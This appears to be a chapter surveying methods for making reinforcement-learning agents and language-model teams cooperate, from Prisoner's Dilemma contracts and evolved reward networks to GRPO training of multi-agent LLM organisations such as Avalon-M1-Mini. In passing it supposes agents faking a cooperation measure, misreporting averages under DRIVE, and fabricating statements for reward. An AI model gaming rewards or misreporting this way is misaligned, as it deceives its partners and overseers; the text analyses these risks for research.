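A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 could require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2.1. The defector then gets 2.9, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A player who cooperates against a defector gets 2.1, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Both players therefore do best to cooperate, and neither has to pay.

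Paying for good behaviour is more expensive than the contract. To persuade a selfish partner to cooperate with a cooperator, a player would have to offer it more than 2 units each round. Over 100 rounds, that is more than 200 of the 300 units the player earns. If both players pay each other, the amounts cancel out, but they still have to make 200 payments and observe every action. With the contract, they only have to agree on it and check that both keep to it.

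The guarantee covers only the total, which the players may divide very unequally. If player 1 can make player 2 a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, player 1 can demand a fee of 1.9 for signing. Player 2 then gets 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it would get without a contract, and player 1 gets 4.9. The total is still 6, so the outcome is efficient in the theorem's sense.

Contracts also need someone who can see a breach and collect the fine. This is simple in a matrix game but harder in Clean Up, where players see only part of the map and a contract would have to define how much cleaning is enough. An agreement to share a percentage of rewards avoids this question, since the agents only need to know what each of them earned. But sharing changes the reward for everything they do, while a contract can target the one action that causes the problem.

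### Evolving the reward

People and animals did not come to care about each other's success through any of these methods. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explored whether something like natural selection could produce suitable rewards. Their agents learned policies by reinforcement learning, while an evolutionary process shaped the rewards they learned from.

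Each agent had a small reward network with 14 parameters. The network took every player's recent rewards and produced a bonus or penalty, which the agent added to its own reward. Periodically, the evolutionary process copied the more successful networks with small random changes. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

The results depended heavily on whose returns guided selection. When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured agents with high individual returns, the networks did not help in Clean Up, where the total return stayed near zero, and helped only moderately in Commons Harvest. A network that makes an agent clean the river helps all five players, but the cleaner eats fewer apples than the others, so selection copies selfish networks more often.

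Two changes overcame this. The first grouped agents by how much they had recently cooperated, so that cleaners mostly played with other cleaners and benefited from each other's work. This requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which an agent might learn to fake. The second gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return, while policies still competed on individual returns. These groups did about as well as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, and no one had to choose the form of the penalty by hand.

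A shared network protects generous agents because every agent they meet has the same motives. But someone then has to assign the networks and judge them by the group's results, which separate owners may not accept. The method also assumes that every agent knows the others' rewards exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest studying noise and deception in later work.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Clean Up, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Commons Harvest, the two parts of the network had large weights with opposite signs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed to react to others taking too much. This is some evidence against a single best reward formula for all games. In both games, networks that used recent rewards worked better than those that used agents' predictions of future reward, probably because those predictions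 are poor early in training.

### Incentives when rewards change size

An incentive may stop working if the rewards change. If defecting against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3, a payment of 2.5 for cooperating is enough to remove the temptation. If all the payoffs double, defecting brings 4 more than cooperating, and the same payment is too small. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that this problem affects both methods with fixed incentives and methods such as LIO, which learn incentives up to a fixed maximum.

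Many learning algorithms rescale rewards automatically, which keeps the size of the learning updates stable, but defecting remains the better choice. Percentage shares are a more natural solution because they grow and shrink with the rewards. Two agents that each keep 55% of their rewards will have the same reason to cooperate after the payoffs double.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a different solution in which agents exchange reward differences. An agent sends its partner a request when its latest result was at least as good as it expected. The partner replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the sender's latest reward. The agents then transfer that amount between them, so the sender ends up with the partner's recent average.

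Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has been defecting against a cooperator. The cooperator's recent average is 0, so after the exchange the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If both players had been cooperating, the defector would get 3 for the first defection, the same as for cooperating, and less for further defections as the partner's average fell. When both players keep doing the same thing, the gap is zero and no reward is transferred.

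In tests on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers steadily increased the rewards during training. DRIVE agents continued to cooperate, while cooperation declined among LIO agents and among agents using MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. All three had cooperated when the rewards stayed the same.

DRIVE makes cooperation the best choice for agents that follow its protocol, but agents can sometimes gain by not following it. The exchange starts only when an agent sends a request, and an agent that has just exploited its partner would do better to stay silent and keep the 5. The partner could also increase what it receives by reporting a lower average than its real one.

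## Groups whose members have different or unknown preferences

Most of the methods so far give every agent the same degree of reward sharing, and the agents don't have to estimate how much weight each partner puts on the others' rewards. Agents with different owners would probably differ in that weight and might not reveal it. An agent that trains only with others like itself can settle into a fixed role, but with varied partners it may have to adapt to each one.

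### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues trained mixed populations as well as the earlier uniform ones, in which every agent had the same target angle for how rewards should turn out. For each mixed population, they drew 30 targets from a bell curve with an average between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained 80 mixed populations per game, 16 for each average. As before, five agents from the population played each episode. The table shows the average total reward and the equality score, where 1 means that all agents earned the same.

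| Average target | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists had split into many helpers and a few agents that ate the apples. McKee and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn a general policy, because such specialists keep to their roles whoever else is in the group. If 6 of the 30 agents ate and the other 24 only helped, about 30% of randomly drawn groups of five would have nobody to eat the apples. Agents that could do both jobs would avoid this problem.

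McKee and colleagues then watched one mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. In Clean Up, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river with more uneaten apples still in view. In HarvestPatch, these agents more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which stopped several agents from stripping the same patch.

The median agent earned about 1.8 times as much in mixed populations as in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 3.4 times as much in Clean Up. But the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed populations' average targets ranged from 15° to 75°, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. A uniform population at 75° might have done as well as the mixed ones. At 45°, the only average the two sets share, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch, with a standard deviation of 236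 among them, and the uniform ones earned 666. Neither kind earned much in Clean Up at 45°. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets raised the median reward slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect on it in Clean Up.

### What a selfish newcomer learns

Udari Madhushani, McKee and others followed this up in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained four agents together in Melting Pot's versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents used the linear form of social value orientation, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. They then froze these agents' policies and trained a newcomer to maximize its own reward alongside them. For comparison, they trained another newcomer with four selfish agents, which had all learned much the same policy.

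| Game | Newcomer trained with selfish partners | Newcomer trained with mixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Always defects | Tends to do what its partner does |
| Chicken | Mixes both actions, whatever its partner does | Tends to do the opposite of its partner |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always defects | Always defects |

In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a selfish agent's best action depends on what its partner does, so the newcomer learned to tell cooperators from defectors by meeting both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can benefit a selfish agent only if its partner responds to it, and none of these partners did.

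The weights explain why. With two agents, angles of 60° and 75° correspond to own shares of 0.37 and 0.21, both below this game's self-interest level of 0.6. The two prosocial agents therefore had no reason to stop cooperating with a partner that exploited them. The other two agents had no reason to cooperate. A population can teach a newcomer to cooperate only if it has members whose behaviour depends on how others treat them.

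### Randomised and uncertain preferences

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents of this kind by drawing a new sharing matrix for every episode and hiding part of it. The training program divides the agents into random groups, which can be as small as one agent. It gives each agent random weights on its own reward and the rewards of others in its group, then rescales that agent's weights to add up to 1. Agents in different groups do not share rewards.

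Each agent then sees the whole matrix with random errors. If $T_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$'s reward, agent $k$ sees

$$\tilde{T}^{k}_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(T_{ij},\, \Sigma^{k}_{ij}\big), \qquad \Sigma^{k}_{ij} \sim U[0, \sigma_{\max}]$$

The program draws the size of the error, $\Sigma$, separately for each agent and each weight, and gives this value to the agent. So one agent may know almost exactly who shares rewards with whom, while another can only guess. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, where each agent knows that it keeps its whole reward.

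The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can teach reciprocity, meaning cooperation with those who cooperate and defection against those who don't. Baker's payoffs are 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone. If an agent's own share is $s$, cooperating instead of defecting changes its reward in that round by $4-6s$, whatever its partner does, so it should cooperate if $s$ is below two-thirds.

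With two agents, both are in the same group in half of the episodes. Suppose agent A knows the weights, agent B knows nothing about them, and A chooses the action that is best for itself in a single round. In three-quarters of the episodes where they are in the same group, A's own share is below two-thirds, so B can learn something from A's action about whether they share rewards.

| What B has seen | Chance that they share rewards | B's expected own share | B's gain from cooperating |
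|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| A cooperated | 100% | 0.5 | +1 |
| A defected | 20% | 0.9 | −1.4 |

B does best by copying A. Once B has learned this, even a selfish A has a reason to cooperate. Over ten rounds with a partner that defects first and then copies A, A earns 16 by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting. Baker points out that economists found in 1982 that uncertainty about an opponent's payoffs can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. Players who knew each other to be selfish would always defect in that game.

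Baker's agents played episodes that lasted ten rounds on average. Selfish learners learned to always defect. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other when tested without shared rewards, and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Larger errors made agents learn to cooperate sooner. When groups shared rewards almost equally and everyone knew it, the agents never learned reciprocity. This fits the explanation above, because an agent that already knows who is on its side doesn't learn that from its partner's behaviour.

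A further experiment varied what the agents knew:

| What the agents see | With each other | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Different errors, of different sizes | Cooperate | Defect |
| Different errors, of the same size | Cooperate | Often keep cooperating |
| The same errors | Defect | Defect |

The agents therefore needed to know different things, so that each could learn from what the other did, and noise alone was not enough. Training also went much better when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an older version of itself, which gave the others more varied behaviour to react to.

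### Reputations and teams

Baker then had three agents take turns playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, two at a time, while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched every round but the last, then played against a partner that had always cooperated or always defected. It usually treated the partner as the partner had treated others. Selfish agents never learned to do this, and neither did agents that trained with random preferences but saw them exactly.

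A harder test required an agent to remember an ally. The agent played a few rounds with another trained agent, watched it play against one that always defected, and then played with both. In some runs the agent cooperated up to 60% more with its ally, but the results were far from perfect, and agents learned to tell the two apart only if they had often trained with older versions of the agents.

Team formation is similar, since each agent has to find out which others will keep choosing it. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out the round. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. If Alice leaves Bob to pair with Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets −2. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences formed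 pairs that often lasted the whole episode. The pairs were more stable when training had divided the agents into groups instead of having all five share rewards.

Baker's most complicated game, Oasis, is a simulated physical world with enough food for two of its three agents. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it survives and −100 when it dies, and it returns 100 steps after dying. Agents can attack one another. Agents with random, uncertain preferences earned more and died less often than selfish learners, and in some settings one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had in effect formed a team and kept it away from the food. Agents trained from the start as a fixed team of two still earned more, so the self-formed teams had not learned to play as well as they could.

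A thousand training iterations in Oasis amounted to about 3.8 million episodes, and the experiment ran for about half a day on eight GPUs and 2,000 CPUs. Baker tested only small groups and expects credit assignment to become much harder in large ones.

In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, agents trained with random preferences also reached high total rewards when tested as selfish agents. But hiding the preferences made no difference in these games. Meeting a wide range of known preferences was enough to produce the high rewards, so these results don't support the explanation based on uncertainty.

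### Sharing along a network

Agents may also differ in whose rewards they care about. In Yi and colleagues' method, for example, agents share rewards only with their neighbours in a network. Some researchers have studied how the pattern of connections affects behaviour. According to Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Haeri found that agents behaved differently across six reward-sharing networks of three agents. Haeri's tasks were purely cooperative, so Gao and Ventresca studied Clean Up and Commons Harvest, with networks of 5 to 20 agents.

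Each agent learned from its own reward plus the rewards of certain neighbours, at full weight. Gao and Ventresca tried three rules for which neighbours counted:

| Neighbours an agent cares about | Who cleans in Clean Up | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | An agent with the most neighbours | Agents with few neighbours |
| Those who form a triangle with it | Some members of the triangle | Agents outside the triangle |
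| Those on the shortest path to the most central agent | Agents other than the central one | The central agent |

In the star network, one central agent is connected to four outer ones. If agents care about all their neighbours, the central agent values everyone's apples equally, while each outer agent values only its own and the central agent's. The central agent therefore has the strongest reason to clean, and in all five training runs it cleaned the river and ate no apples. If agents instead care only about those on the way to the most central agent, the outer agents care about the central agent, but the central agent cares about no other agent. The central agent then ate apples while others cleaned.

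Under the triangle rule, the members of each triangle form a team, and agents outside are selfish. The members of each triangle divided the work, with some specialising in cleaning and others in harvesting. Agents outside never cleaned and generally collected more apples than the members. The team had no way to stop them from eating apples that its work had made possible.

In this version of Commons Harvest, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, agents can give up some of their own reward to fire a beam that reduces an outsider's reward. Agents that cared about many neighbours often fired more than others and earned less. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishing greedy agents to protect the neighbours' apples. But the central agent in the star network learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately, and the group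 earned less than in any other network. The number of shots alone therefore doesn't show whether a group is cooperating.

### Fairness among unequal agents

Agents can have the same preferences and still differ in what they earn or can do. This causes trouble for methods that compare rewards, such as inequity aversion, which treat a difference in rewards as a sign that someone has behaved selfishly. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give an example in which two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The rewards are years in prison with a minus sign:

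| First prisoner, second prisoner | Rewards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, −5 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −8 | 8 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −7 | 5 |

Suppose the second prisoner has an envy weight of $a$, which penalises it for being behind. Defecting against a cooperator raises its own reward by 1 and narrows the gap by 3, for a total gain of $1+3a$. The penalty is meant to encourage fairness, but here it makes defecting more attractive.

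Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's reward from 0 for its worst possible outcome to 1 for its best, then compare the rescaled rewards. Both prisoners score 0.67 when they cooperate, so there is no gap. If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, the second scores 1 and the first scores 0. The defector is now ahead, so a guilt penalty can discourage defection.

In a Markov game, the agents don't know these ranges in advance, so the method uses the lowest and highest values each agent's running reward total has reached so far in the episode. Older rewards count less in this total. An agent that has just reached its highest total scores 1 even if others have kept it from eating more than a few apples, so the method can miss some unfairness.

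Demir and colleagues make two other changes. They assign a larger penalty for unfairness to agents that can affect the environment more, with weights they set by hand. They also have each agent compare itself directly only with agents it can see. For an agent out of sight, it uses the most recent estimate held by a visible agent.

They tested these changes together in two games. In Coins, each of two agents earns reward for any coin it picks up, but if the coin belongs to the other agent, that agent loses twice what it would have earned by picking it up. If both agents pick up every coin they can, about half of the coins each one takes belong to the other, so gains and losses cancel out and both earn nothing. Selfish learners did this even when one agent's coins were worth 1.5 and the other's 0.5. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, and the adjusted version led both agents to collect only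 their own coins.

In Commons Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the penalty for being behind was so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. With a 45° target angle, the low earners instead aimed their beams at the high earners, which kept them from eating and so narrowed the gap. The adjusted versions largely removed both problems. They also reduced fighting when half of the agents had a wider beam instead of different rewards. The main experiments made all three changes at once, so they don't show how much each contributed.

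### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot's test scenarios can reveal whether an agent that cooperates with its training partners behaves differently with strangers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, an agent faces ten kinds of test. Some partners always cooperate or always defect, and one cooperates three times and then defects. Others respond to the agent, for example by copying its last action or by defecting for the rest of the episode after the agent defects once or twice. In Externality Mushrooms, one or two tested agents join a group of cooperators or defectors.

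Madhushani and colleagues gave their selfish newcomers these tests. In each test, the best of the compared agents scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The table shows the averages, and its last column is for agents that had trained directly with the test partners.

| Game | Trained with mixed partners | Trained with selfish partners | Trained with the test partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
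| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Training with mixed preferences helped only slightly in the Stag Hunt and did not help in Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each method had three training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the ten tests involve partners that respond to the agent, so an agent that always defects misses many chances for mutual cooperation. In Externality Mushrooms, agents did better when they also trained with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners. This raised the score to 0.76 with mixed-preference partners and 0.85 with selfish ones, so variety in skill seems to have mattered more there than variety in preferences.

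All these newcomers were selfish, but they trained with prosocial agents, whose behavior is more directly relevant to shared rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial agents kept cooperating with a stranger, and the stranger learned to exploit them.

Agapiou and colleagues found that agents trained on the group's average reward had lower overall scores. Strangers may have exploited these agents, but the credit assignment problem could also explain the scores.

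Baker's agents were better protected, since they cooperated with one another and defected against constant defectors. Melting Pot includes a partner that would be a harder test for them. It defects until the agent defects against it, then copies the agent. An agent that strictly copies its partner would punish the first defection, and the two would then keep defecting forever. To do well, the agent has to punish its partner and then be the first to cooperate again.

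## Language-model agents trained on team rewards

Most of the agents described so far were small networks that learned one game from scratch. Researchers now use much the same methods to train groups of language models. A language model is already a policy in the sense used here. It observes the text so far, including its instructions and any messages from other agents, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). It starts with skills such as writing code and searching the web, so training mostly has to teach the group to use these skills together.

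### One score for a whole attempt

The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A group of agents attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt. If $R^i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, the advantage of that attempt is

$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The algorithm then makes every token in the better attempts more probable and every token in the worse ones less probable. Because it compares attempts with one another, it does not need a second large network to predict how well each attempt should go.

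Suppose a team attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a failed one −0.58. If one agent in a successful attempt only sent confusing messages, the algorithm reinforces those messages with the same advantage of 1.73. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing, so the models must be able to succeed occasionally before training starts.

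The agents can have separate weights or all be copies of one model with different instructions. If they are copies, training on one agent's experience changes all of them.

### Giving agents different credit

The simplest choice is to give all the agents the same outcome reward, so that each agent's own share is $1/n$. Some developers avoid this because of the credit assignment problem. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes two alternatives from Chinese AI companies. The developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that plans and assigns the work, and froze the weights of the agents that carry it out, because they found joint training unstable and thought it too unclear which agents deserved credit. This gives the planner an ordinary single-agent problem, but the other agents can't learn to do their parts better. The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a bonus for collaboration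 and a penalty for slowness to the team's outcome reward.

A more specific bonus can help when winning or losing reveals little about what an agent did well. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games in which players have hidden roles and vote on whom to trust. Training on wins and losses alone did not reliably teach the models to play well. They improved further when teammates trained together with added rewards for reading other players and influencing them.

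Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, keep the single outcome reward and change only what each agent's result is compared with. Their search team has a verifier that decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent that looks for it and an answer agent that writes the reply. The search agent works in only some of the attempts, and these may go better or worse than average. Feng and colleagues therefore calculate a separate mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each agent $k$, using only the steps in which that agent acted:

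$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the team makes eight attempts at a question. The verifier calls the search agent once in each of four attempts, and one of those four attempts succeeds. The four attempts without a search all succeed.

| Search agent's advantage | Successful search | Each failed search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all eight attempts | 0.77 | −1.29 | −0.77 |
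| Compared with its own four attempts | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

With the common baseline, the updates mostly make whatever the search agent did less probable. In principle, subtracting a different constant doesn't change the average direction of a policy-gradient update, because making every possible action less probable is impossible. But it does add noise. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to

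$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which is 1.4 in this example and 1 with separate baselines. It can be much larger when an agent's typical results are far from the team's average, and a few very large updates can undo earlier learning.

They tested this on the search team and on a pair of agents that solve and check maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with each question attempted 16 times.

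| Task and model | Single agent | Team, common baseline | Team, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4B, shared weights | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, 4B, separate weights | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, 8B, shared weights | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, 8B, separate weights | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B, shared weights | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3B, separate weights | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
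| Search, 7B, shared weights | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7B, separate weights | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

4B means four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Separate baselines did better in all eight comparisons. The paper's headline gain for search is 15.2% relative to the earlier score, or about 5 percentage points. Most of that comes from the last row, where the team with the common baseline learned never to call its search agent. In the other three search settings, the gain averaged less than 2 points. The successful 7B teams were barely better than one agent trained alone.

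Separate baselines make the updates steadier, but every agent in an attempt still receives the same score. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that dividing credit among the agents remains a problem.

### Rewards for useful messages

A training program can also calculate the value of an individual message if the task is simple enough. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. A table rates several options as poor, average or good (−1, 0 or +1) on several attributes, and the team has to pick the option with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings and has to get the rest from its teammates.

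The program knows the whole table and keeps track of what each agent has seen or heard. From this record, $K_i$ for agent $i$, it calculates the probability $P(y^* \mid K_i)$ that the correct option $y^*$ is the best one. It then adds up how surprising the correct answer would be to each agent:

$$\Phi = -\sum_{i} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$. It is worth two bits if it doubles the probability for two listeners, and nothing if both already knew the rating. This is close to a difference reward, since it compares what the team knows with and without the message. The comparison is easy to calculate here because the program only has to leave one rating out of a formula, not replay the conversation.

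An agent could invent a rating that happened to favour the right option, so the method gives an information reward for a statement only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it, and it penalises fabricated statements. A true statement can also mislead listeners at first, for instance when the best option has one poor rating, so honest reports never receive negative information rewards. The reward for a question depends on the value a truthful answer would have. Agents are also rewarded for using what they have heard, which the program checks by asking each of them privately for its choice and its totals.

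Three models with four to eight billion parameters were trained this way, each playing every member of its team. All three improved on seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on. Their combined scores were higher than those of the comparison methods, which included training in the same environment on only the team's final result. The models also shared more of their private evidence and ignored their teammates less often. But the calculation only works for tasks in which a program can list every relevant fact. For open-ended work, the method relies on the models carrying over habits they learned from rating tables.

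### Avalon-M1-Mini

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, tested whether a large team can learn without any of these refinements. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists, writing a job description for each. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

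The training program adds up all the agents' rewards from an attempt, without discounting. It compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, usually in groups of 16, and applies the resulting advantage to every token the agents wrote. Many of the tasks give partial credit, for example for the proportion of a program's tests that pass.

A team reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel, because a slow success scores as well as a fast one. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They also added penalties for malformed or failed tool calls, and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. The last penalty gave the chief a reason to hire even when extra specialists didn't help with the task.

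The model first learned from 38,374 examples produced by another model, GLM-5.2. It then trained with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on 147 environments, including software projects, financial trading and scientific research. In a fifth of the attempts, an agent worked alone, but teams produced about 90% of the tokens used in training.

The signal-to-noise ratio for one of nine agents with a team reward is 0.35, by the formula given earlier for independent contributors. The researchers reduced the noise with large batches, which grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts per step. They still consider these batches small for the problem and aren't sure the approach would work with hundreds of agents.

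On 16 benchmarks not used in training, the average score rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after. This average covers a single agent and teams with budgets of two, four and eight hires, so the gain includes general improvement as well as better teamwork. To measure what teamwork added, Zarov and colleagues compared the trained model's organisations with the same model working alone. In one comparison, the single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation. In another, eight agents worked on the task separately, and the model then picked one of their answers.

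| Benchmark | Alone | Two hires | Eight hires | Alone, as many tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| DRACO-Internal (research) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
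| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The eight-hire organisation raised the score on mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%, but a single agent that wrote as many tokens reached 38.8%. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, letting a single agent think longer achieved about four-fifths of the total gain. Over all 14 benchmarks with these comparisons, the organisation averaged less than a point above either alternative. It did best on work that can be split up and recombined, such as the professional tasks.

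Zarov and colleagues conclude that organisations do not help with coding. Two hires raised the SWE-Bench Pro score from 27.5% to 35.3%, but the percentages suggest that the test had only 51 problems, which would make the difference four problems. With eight hires, the score fell below that of a single agent.

The clearer advantage was speed. A proof took the organisation 48 minutes, compared with 132 for the single agent writing as many tokens. On average, the organisation was about three times as fast as longer thinking and nearly twice as fast as the separate attempts. The researchers calculated these times from fixed processing speeds, so the speedup on real hardware could differ.

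Training seems to have taught Avalon-M1-Mini to work in this kind of organisation. With eight hires, it beat its single-agent score on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Two other models, given the same arrangement without this training, scored lower than they did alone on 12 of 16, though this may only be because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

We can't tell how much of the model's overall improvement came from training as a team, because the researchers couldn't afford to train another model alone, on the same environments and with the same amount of computing, for comparison. They also didn't compare their single advantage with a method that estimates each agent's contribution. The experiment shows that a useful organisation can learn from one collective score, but it might have learned more with another method.

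### How the organisations divided the work

The organisations changed during training in ways nobody had specified. In software projects, the chief at first usually gave each specialist a different component to build. Later, it more often hired a lead engineer to build the central part and had the others test, review and extend it.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead engineers among those hired for software projects | 1% | 11% |
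| Opening plans that divide building by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans that organise building, testing and review around one builder | 22% | 49% |
| Attempts in which one agent reviews another's work | 40% | 67% |

Despite their title, the lead engineers spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. They used tools for productive work twice as often as the others. Their teammates followed what they were doing by reading the record of their work.

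Coordination took up 12% of working time in organisations with one specialist and 30% in those with eight. In the best-scoring attempts by large teams, it took up only 15% to 20%, so the largest teams may have been talking too much. The amount of code grew more slowly than the number of specialists, $N$. It rose roughly as $N^{0.41}$, so organisations with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as those with one. This slow growth is partly because the chief can write code too, and line counts don't measure code quality.

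The agents had some basis for their hierarchy, because the researchers built in the role of chief executive and the model had learned from human writing, which contains many descriptions of companies. Zarov and colleagues can't say which of the changes improved the scores. Agents planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of team attempts at the start of training and about 60% near the end. This helpfulness may not extend to people outside the team, as the next section discusses.

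### A worker and an idler

A rising team score does not show that the agents are cooperating. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) checked for cooperation by watching what their agents did in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soups. Their models had only about two to four billion parameters.

The models could not play by choosing single movements. In Clean Up, one of them fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its moves but never turned to face the dirt. Training raised this share to 98.4%, because the algorithm could reinforce only what the agents already did, and they never earned a reward. Mao and Perrault therefore gave each agent a list of larger actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt or picking up an onion, and a conventional program carried out the agent's choice. A larger model, Claude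 Opus 4.8, wrote each game's list from its code. The program then learned from random play which actions were impossible in a given situation and left them off the list.

All the agents received the team's total reward and used the same frozen language model. Each also had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The table gives average totals over 20 test episodes for one four-billion-parameter model after a single training run.

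| What the agents had | Clean Up, apples | Overcooked, soups | Commons Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single movements, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, untrained | 0 | 0.2 | 77 |
| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90 |
| Menu, an adapter for each agent | 93 | 6.8 | 96 |

In the main experiment, with four models and five training runs each, every model learned to play all three games. Mao and Perrault compare these results with a baseline of zero, which comes from agents choosing single movements. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training in Commons Harvest, where agents collected 77 apples with the menu alone.

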